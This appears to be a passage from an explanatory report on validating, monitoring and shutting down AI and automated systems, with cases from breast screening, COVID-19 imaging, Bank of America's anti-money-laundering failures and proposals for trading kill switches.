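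Fixing faults as testing finds them does not help enough, because each remaining fault tends to appear less often than the last. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. They estimated that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The reliability calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, which no practical experiment can confirm at such low failure rates.

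Their paper describes one favourable case. A system that receives one input a day, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the same target after about 1.3 years of testing. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to an aircraft's controls, since a computer can process stored scans far faster than patients arrive. But someone also has to find out whether each answer was right. For a mammogram, that can mean waiting two years to see whether a woman with a clear result develops cancer.

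Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". So if a team can show only that its system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, it should design the surrounding procedures to withstand failures at about that rate.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast screening on a scale that few medical systems reach. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography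 screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the system had already been trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

In 2023, the researchers published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed no sign that radiologists were finding fewer cancers with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading work was 44 percent lower with AI.

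The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It was chosen because screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

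News reports described the result as a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, which they narrowly did. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though a reduction remains more likely than not.

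The confidence interval is wide because it depends on the 175 interval cancers, not on the number of women. If the 12 percent difference held, a trial would need about 570,000 women for the interval to exclude the possibility of no difference. Few organisations could run a trial of that size for every new version of a product.

The clearest improvement was in sensitivity. Radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers at screening with AI (80.5 percent) and 262 of 355 without it (73.8 percent), with no loss of specificity. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused illness. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity, and the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so we can't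 tell from it how many women benefited.

The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether results differed between racial or ethnic groups. Results also depend on how a clinic uses the software, as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading reduced the number of women called back for more tests by 20.5 percent, compared with 4 percent in another Swedish study, in which one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram.

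According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. The trial led by Kristina Lång provides weaker evidence for regions that buy different software or change how many radiologists read each image, so she recommends continuous monitoring.

### Why the COVID-19 imaging models were not ready

In 2020, many researchers published models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, or predicting how ill a patient would become. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* reviewed this work. Its search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 of those passed a quality check. The reviewers found that none of the models in these 62 studies was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or underlying biases.

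Suppose a developer collects 1,000 scans of COVID-19 patients from one hospital and 1,000 scans of healthy people from another, whose machine prints a small letter in the corner of each scan. A model that relies only on the letter will classify every test scan from these two hospitals correctly. At a third hospital, where no scan has the letter, it will diagnose everyone with COVID-19. Testing the model on a few dozen scans from the third hospital would reveal the fault, which more scans from the first two would not.

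The review covered research models and MASAI tested a finished system, so comparing them doesn't show how often medical AI fails. Doctors in 2020 couldn't have waited for a trial like MASAI, which took nearly five years from its first patient to its final results. But urgency was a poor reason to skip the early steps, because checking where the scans came from takes days and testing on another hospital's scans might take a few weeks.

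### What each sector requires in 2026

US banks mostly check their own models, while companies that sell medical devices need a regulator's permission. The US military both buys its weapons and decides whether they are ready.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, although a bank with an urgent need may use the model first under tighter limits or closer monitoring. Banks should also have models from outside suppliers validated. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to change the model. It also advises banks to consider models that rely on the same data or assumptions, which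 can be a source of common-cause failure.

However, the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents and most software that follows fixed rules. A program like Knight's order router would probably not count as a model, even if it belonged to a bank. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones and agents, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Until they act, each bank has to decide how to test a system built on a language model.

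The UK's equivalent, supervisory statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. In it, the Bank of England's supervisors set out their expectations, including independent validation, and tell banks to consider applying the relevant parts to important rule-based methods as well.

Companies need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI medical devices that could put patients at significant risk. The FDA authorises many of these devices because they are similar enough to an existing one, often without requiring a randomised trial. Some have stronger evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In 900 people with diabetes, its sensitivity was 87.2 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent, which met targets set in advance for the FDA.

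A company that expects to update its model can also submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The company can then correct for distribution shift quickly, but the safety of each update depends on tests the company chose earlier and carries out itself. Software that does not meet the definition of a medical device, such as an AI scribe, does not go through this process.

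The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. It requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven does not qualify because it suggests targets for people to approve, although a strike based on a bad suggestion can kill just as many people.

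CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, not just drones and missiles. This would not cover Maven while people still approve its targets, but it would cover a later version that acted alone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by the 3 September deadline.

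The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It previously had 94 people, a defence official told DefenseScoop. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The office also ended all its work with the research institute that supported it, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

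With about half its former staff, the office will probably find fewer faults in weapons or take longer to find them, just as the military is buying more autonomous systems. A larger office would not guarantee safer weapons, however, since nobody corrected the fault that operational tests had found in Patriot.

Some of the military's rules have become stricter. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires developers to record which AI models they used.

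The leaders of a new Pentagon programme for autonomous weapons wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test available, but a fault found in combat may already have killed someone.

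## Monitoring and stopping a system after release

Testing before release covers a system and its surroundings only as they were at the time. Later, the mix of patients can change, a supplier's data feed can break or someone can edit a setting, so an organisation has to keep measuring how the system performs. It also needs enough staff to act on the results, and a shutdown method that does less harm than the fault.

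### Early signals and late ones

The most convincing evidence of whether a system is working usually arrives last. A hospital can notice within minutes that its laboratory has stopped sending blood counts, but may need days to learn whether a sepsis alert was right. A breast-screening programme may wait two years to find out which cancers it missed.

| What to watch | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it misses |
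|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Seconds to days | Missing, late or unusual data | Wrong data that looks normal |
| Outputs | Seconds to days | A sudden jump in alarms or orders | An error that has been there from the start |
| User overrides | Minutes to weeks | Errors that users can see | Errors that users accept |
| Outcomes | Days to years | Whether the system was right | Cases that nobody followed up |

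A faulty system can do more harm the longer it keeps acting before evidence of the fault arrives. Suppose a company uses a price model to buy 1,000 houses a month and resells each one after five months. If the model starts to overvalue houses in January, the first disappointing sales come in June, when the company has already overpaid for about 5,000 houses. A rise in the number of local sellers cutting their prices would be weaker evidence, but it would arrive months earlier.

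Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. If nurses dismissed 70 percent of alerts last month and 90 percent this month, the alarm may have got worse or the ward may have been busier. A fall in overrides doesn't necessarily mean the system has improved, since automation bias can also cause one.

Outcome data can also be wrong or missing. A nurse who responds to an alert may treat an infection so early that sepsis never develops, and the hospital then records a useful alert as a false one. A bank that investigates only high-scoring customers learns nothing about the others. To estimate how many suspicious customers the monitor misses, staff can also investigate a random sample of those below the threshold. If they check 200 out of 10,000 such customers and find 4 who should have raised suspicion, the monitor has probably missed about 200 of the 10,000, though the true number could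 be anywhere from about 55 to 500.

### The population stability index

Analysts often look for distribution shift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input or a score into bins, then compare the share of cases in each bin with the share they expected from the data used to build the model:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

For example, a hospital might have built a model on patients of whom half were under 40, and now find that it treats many more older people:

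| Age | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 and over | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The PSI is about 0.24. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a minor shift and one above 0.25 a large shift. The shift in this example falls just short of large, even though the share of patients aged 65 and over has doubled.

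A fixed cut-off works badly for small samples. Even when nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bins, that is 0.09 for 100 patients and 0.0009 for 10,000, so a small clinic would often see a "shift" that was only noise.

The PSI also measures change rather than harm. If the hospital's model is equally accurate at every age, the shift in the table does no harm. Some serious faults leave the PSI at zero. The health risk score that predicted cost would have passed this check every month, because its label was wrong from the first day. If a software error attached each patient's blood results to someone else's record, the overall distribution would stay the same. An out-of-date record, like the one at Minab, may look stable because nobody has changed it.

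Bank of America also failed to notice stale data in its sanctions screening, which compares customers and payments with a file based on the official US list. In May and June 2023, a supplier's mistake kept changes to the official list out of that file for about five weeks. This account comes from Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a blog summary of the bank's settlement with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions. The bank processed six transactions for organisations that should have been in the file. It discovered the mistake in July, about a month after another US bank blocked one of the payments.

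Comparing the file with the official list every day would have found the mistake far sooner than any drift statistic. In February 2025 the file again failed to load new names, this time because of a fault in the bank's own systems. The bank processed 26 transactions for a sanctioned ship management company in one day and took almost a week to get the update fully working.

### How failures of medical devices surface

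Hospitals and manufacturers see different parts of a device's record, so regulators depend on reports from both. In the United States, the FDA generally gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if repeated. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. A serious problem can lead to a recall, which often means correcting the device, for example with a software update, while it remains in use.

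The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, and warns that they cannot establish how often a device fails or whether it caused an injury. A hypothetical surgical navigation system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, illustrates both problems. Suppose its maker adds an AI feature, and injury reports rise from 6 in the year before to 60 in the year after:

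| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Injuries | 60 | 300 |
| Share of injuries reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 6 | 60 |
| Injuries per 1,000 operations | 3 | 3 |

Reports have risen tenfold with no change in the risk to each patient, because surgeons use the system more often and report more of the injuries. If use and reporting had stayed the same, that rise would have meant ten times the risk. The database doesn't contain the first three rows of the table, so its readers can't tell whether the rise came from greater risk or from more use and reporting.

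An injury report does not establish what caused the injury. A surgeon can damage an artery even when the screen shows the instrument's position correctly. To determine the cause, investigators would need the software's log of the displayed position, a scan showing where the instrument really was, and the software version in use. A rise in reports is a good reason to collect that evidence, and sometimes to suspend the feature in the meantime.

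Incident reports are better at revealing sudden malfunctions than a gradual loss of accuracy. If a system for diabetic eye disease is designed to find 87 percent of cases, each missed case looks like one of the expected 13 percent, and the doctor may never learn that the system missed it. To detect a fall to 80 percent, a clinic would need at least 100 confirmed cases, including those the system had missed. A clinic with five cases a month would need 20 months to collect them, but 20 such clinics pooling their data could do it in one month.

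Most makers of AI devices have no general duty to keep measuring accuracy in this way, though the FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency proposed that makers plan how to monitor performance after release. That September, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Makers often lack the outcome data they need because hospitals hold it, so a monitoring plan is of little use without an agreement to share data.

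### Bank of America's uninvestigated alerts

Monitoring can also fail after it has found something. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, mostly over its system for detecting money laundering. This section includes the case as a comparison with AI systems. According to *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026), the automated systems at issue followed fixed rules, though it is unclear whether the bank used any AI.

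The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed a $1.2 billion penalty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $750 million penalty. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) explains that FinCEN credited the OCC's penalty against its own, so the two should not be added together. The separate sanctions settlement cost $11.7 million.

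Unlike Knight Capital and Two Sigma, the bank admitted the facts. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), it wilfully broke the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. Here, "wilfully" includes reckless disregard, so the admission does not mean that anyone intended to help criminals. The law requires banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that justify a report.

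The bank's monitor, Event Processor, scored alerts and grouped them by customer. It opened a case for investigators only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Staff had first set this threshold by judgement and kept it until December 2023. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the system gave some high-risk factors only one point. A customer could therefore trigger 19 one-point alerts in 13 months without the system opening a case.

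The bank had checked below the threshold, as good monitoring requires. When staff examined groups that scored just under 20 points, between 38 and 45 percent led to a suspicious activity report. That rate makes the threshold hard to defend, even though any threshold will miss some cases and investigating every alert would waste most of the investigators' time.

Managers had other reasons to keep it. A 2021 recalibration aimed at "case load reduction" lowered the risk weights overall. In 2023 the head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the repeat test found that the system was "working as intended". After the bank lowered the threshold, a review of past activity found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering nearly $4 billion, an average of about $450,000 each. These reports describe suspicions, and many of the customers may have done nothing illegal.

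From 2019 to 2023, between 18 and 44 percent of the activity that the system did capture was never investigated, according to Crowley and Priamursky's summary of the OCC's 2026 order. In 2024 the bank had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator.

The bank's own projections suggest it was about 750 people short. According to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026), it expected to need that many more staff to handle the roughly 16,000 investigations a month that the lower threshold would add, or about 21 per person. If every alert in the backlog had needed its own investigation, those 750 people would have taken more than a year to clear it, even working on nothing else. Grouping related alerts would have shortened the job, but a delay of even a few months makes a report much less useful to the police.

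An alert helps only once someone investigates it, so a firm has to plan its staffing and its alert threshold together. It also has to watch for managers who raise the threshold to make up for a shortage of staff. A backlog of 200,000 alerts is at least visible, whereas activity just below the threshold never enters the backlog, so a manager who looks only at the backlog's size will think the problem has gone away.

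For several years, subpoenas, police inquiries and other external events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. A bank can also use such events to estimate how much its monitor misses, by checking how many of the customers named in them the monitor had already flagged. If it had flagged 40 out of 100, its sensitivity for such customers would be about 40 percent. This figure may not hold for less serious cases, because the police mostly ask about serious ones.

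The sanctions screening system had a different problem because it automatically reused analysts' decisions. When an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, a rule suppressed later alerts that matched it exactly. This saves a lot of work when an innocent customer shares a name with someone on the list. But the rule also repeated analysts' mistakes, and it was one of three main reasons the bank sent 403 payments worth $14.3 million to or through blocked banks, as Mr. Sanctions explains.

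Suppose analysts wrongly clear 1 alert in 100, and a customer attempts 50 identical payments. Without the rule, an analyst checks every payment, and an average of 0.5 payments get through. After a mistake, another analyst will almost certainly stop the next payment and can then trace the one that got through. With the rule, the first mistake releases every later payment without another check, so about 11 get through on average. A bank could keep most of the saving by making each clearance expire after a few months, or whenever the sanctions list changes.

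Known faults sometimes went unfixed. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) cited Bank of America for failing to correct a previously reported problem. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that more than a year later, the bank was still not escalating suspicious activity properly, and its auditors had missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) describes how Merrill Lynch used the bank's monitoring software with a known flaw for years and failed to file hundreds of reports.

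Regulators complained that investigators never saw much of what Bank of America's technology had found. The bank said, perhaps correctly, that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and dedicated thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, and that it was "far along" with the work regulators had asked for, according to Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty*.

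### Rollback and automatic limits

If a new version causes problems, the simplest remedy is often a rollback, which restores the last version that worked. A rollback requires the old software, its settings and data in a format the old software can still read. Staff should practise rollbacks in advance, because an improvised one can spread the fault, as when Knight Capital's attempt started the faulty code on seven more servers.

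Rollback can't undo what the system has already done. If a clinic returns to an earlier version of its AI scribe, the allergies that the newer version invented stay in patients' records. To find them, the clinic needs a record of which version wrote each note. A useful incident log also keeps the input, the output, the user's response and the time, and includes errors caught before they did harm. Rollback also doesn't help if the previous version had the same fault, as at Bank of America.

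An automatic limit can act before anyone understands the problem. It might cap the money a trading system can commit in a minute, or the number of payments a rule can release without review. The limit should run in separate software, so that a fault in the main system doesn't also disable the limit.

A stricter limit catches more faults but also causes more needless stops. A monitor that checks a trading system every minute makes nearly 100,000 checks in a year of US trading. If a healthy system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tripping the limit at each check, the monitor will stop it about ten times a year for no reason. Staff may then start overriding the limit out of habit. Requiring two bad readings in a row would prevent most false stops, but it would delay the response to a real fault by a minute.

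### When to use a kill switch

A person deciding whether to stop a system rarely knows whether it is really faulty. Suppose the chance of a fault is *p*, stopping a faulty system would prevent harm *L*, and stopping a healthy one would cause harm *C*. Stopping does less harm on average when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For a trading firm, a needless stop might cost $100,000 in lost business, while a fault like Knight's costs $10 million a minute. At those figures, the firm should stop trading if it thinks there is even a 1 percent chance of such a fault, without waiting for a committee to agree.

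For a hospital alarm, *C* can be much larger. If switching off a healthy alarm does half as much harm as leaving a faulty one running, staff should wait until the chance of a fault is above one in three. But if extra nurses can do the checks by hand, cutting *C* to a twentieth of *L*, staff should switch the alarm off once the chance of a fault passes about 5 percent. A good backup is therefore valuable even when nobody uses it, because it lets staff act on weaker evidence.

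The same reasoning suggests that the people on duty should be able to stop a fast system without asking permission, and should know that managers won't punish an honest mistake. Restarting it can require a senior person's approval and evidence that someone has found the fault. Long failures are more likely when any operator can restart a system but only a director can stop it. If many people can stop the system, one of them may do it carelessly or maliciously, so the software should record who stopped it and why.

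Some systems should never stop completely. If Bank of America had switched off its money-laundering monitor because it missed too much, the bank would have missed even more. A trading firm can instead block new positions but let its traders close old ones, and a hospital can turn off a model's risk scores but keep the simple alarm for a dangerously low pulse. Staff also need to practise working without the system, or they may no longer be able to do the job when it stops.

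### How prepared is the financial industry?

Many banks may have no such arrangements for AI. Crosman (2026) reports, in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, that a Wolters Kluwer study found most banks unprepared to stop or report an AI model that had gone wrong. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks and benefits when they feel unprepared, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The percentage also doesn't measure how dangerous the models are, and a bank needs an emergency switch for a tool that makes payments but not for one that summarises meetings.

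Lawyers in Britain warned in October 2026 that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was about to act on failings in the use of AI that it had detected at more than 200 financial companies, according to Davidson (2026). This suggests that the problems go well beyond a few careless firms. But we can't tell how common the failings are without knowing how many firms the FCA examined, and the count may combine missing paperwork with faults that cost customers money.

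In January, British members of parliament on the Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the FCA and the Bank of England exposed the public to potentially serious harm, and in April the two regulators agreed to take steps in response. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports these events and describes a speech by Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor.

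Breeden was concerned that many AI trading agents might respond to the same event in the same way. Each firm's agent could stay within its own limits while all of them sold together and pushed prices down further. The Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate what makes agents behave like a herd. They are also considering whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

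Exchanges already have simpler switches. In the United States, trading in shares normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent during the day. This halt works without anyone knowing which traders use AI. It probably would not have helped with Knight Capital, though, because the firm's purchases and sales nearly balanced and so had little effect on the index. A switch that stopped only AI agents could be more precise, but regulators would need to know which orders came from them, and many orders will come from a mixture of people and software.

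Halting a market also harms people who depend on it. A pension fund that needs cash can't sell its shares during the halt, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. If a shut-off switch removed the AI agents that did most of the buying and selling, the remaining traders could struggle to agree on prices.

Payments are even harder to stop, because people need to buy food and firms need to pay wages. Breeden suggested that regulators consider ways for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine planned for in its 2022 Power Banking programme. She also raised the possibility of requiring key firms to keep completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. Such backups are expensive and may sit unused for years, but without them a bank might have to keep a faulty payment system running.
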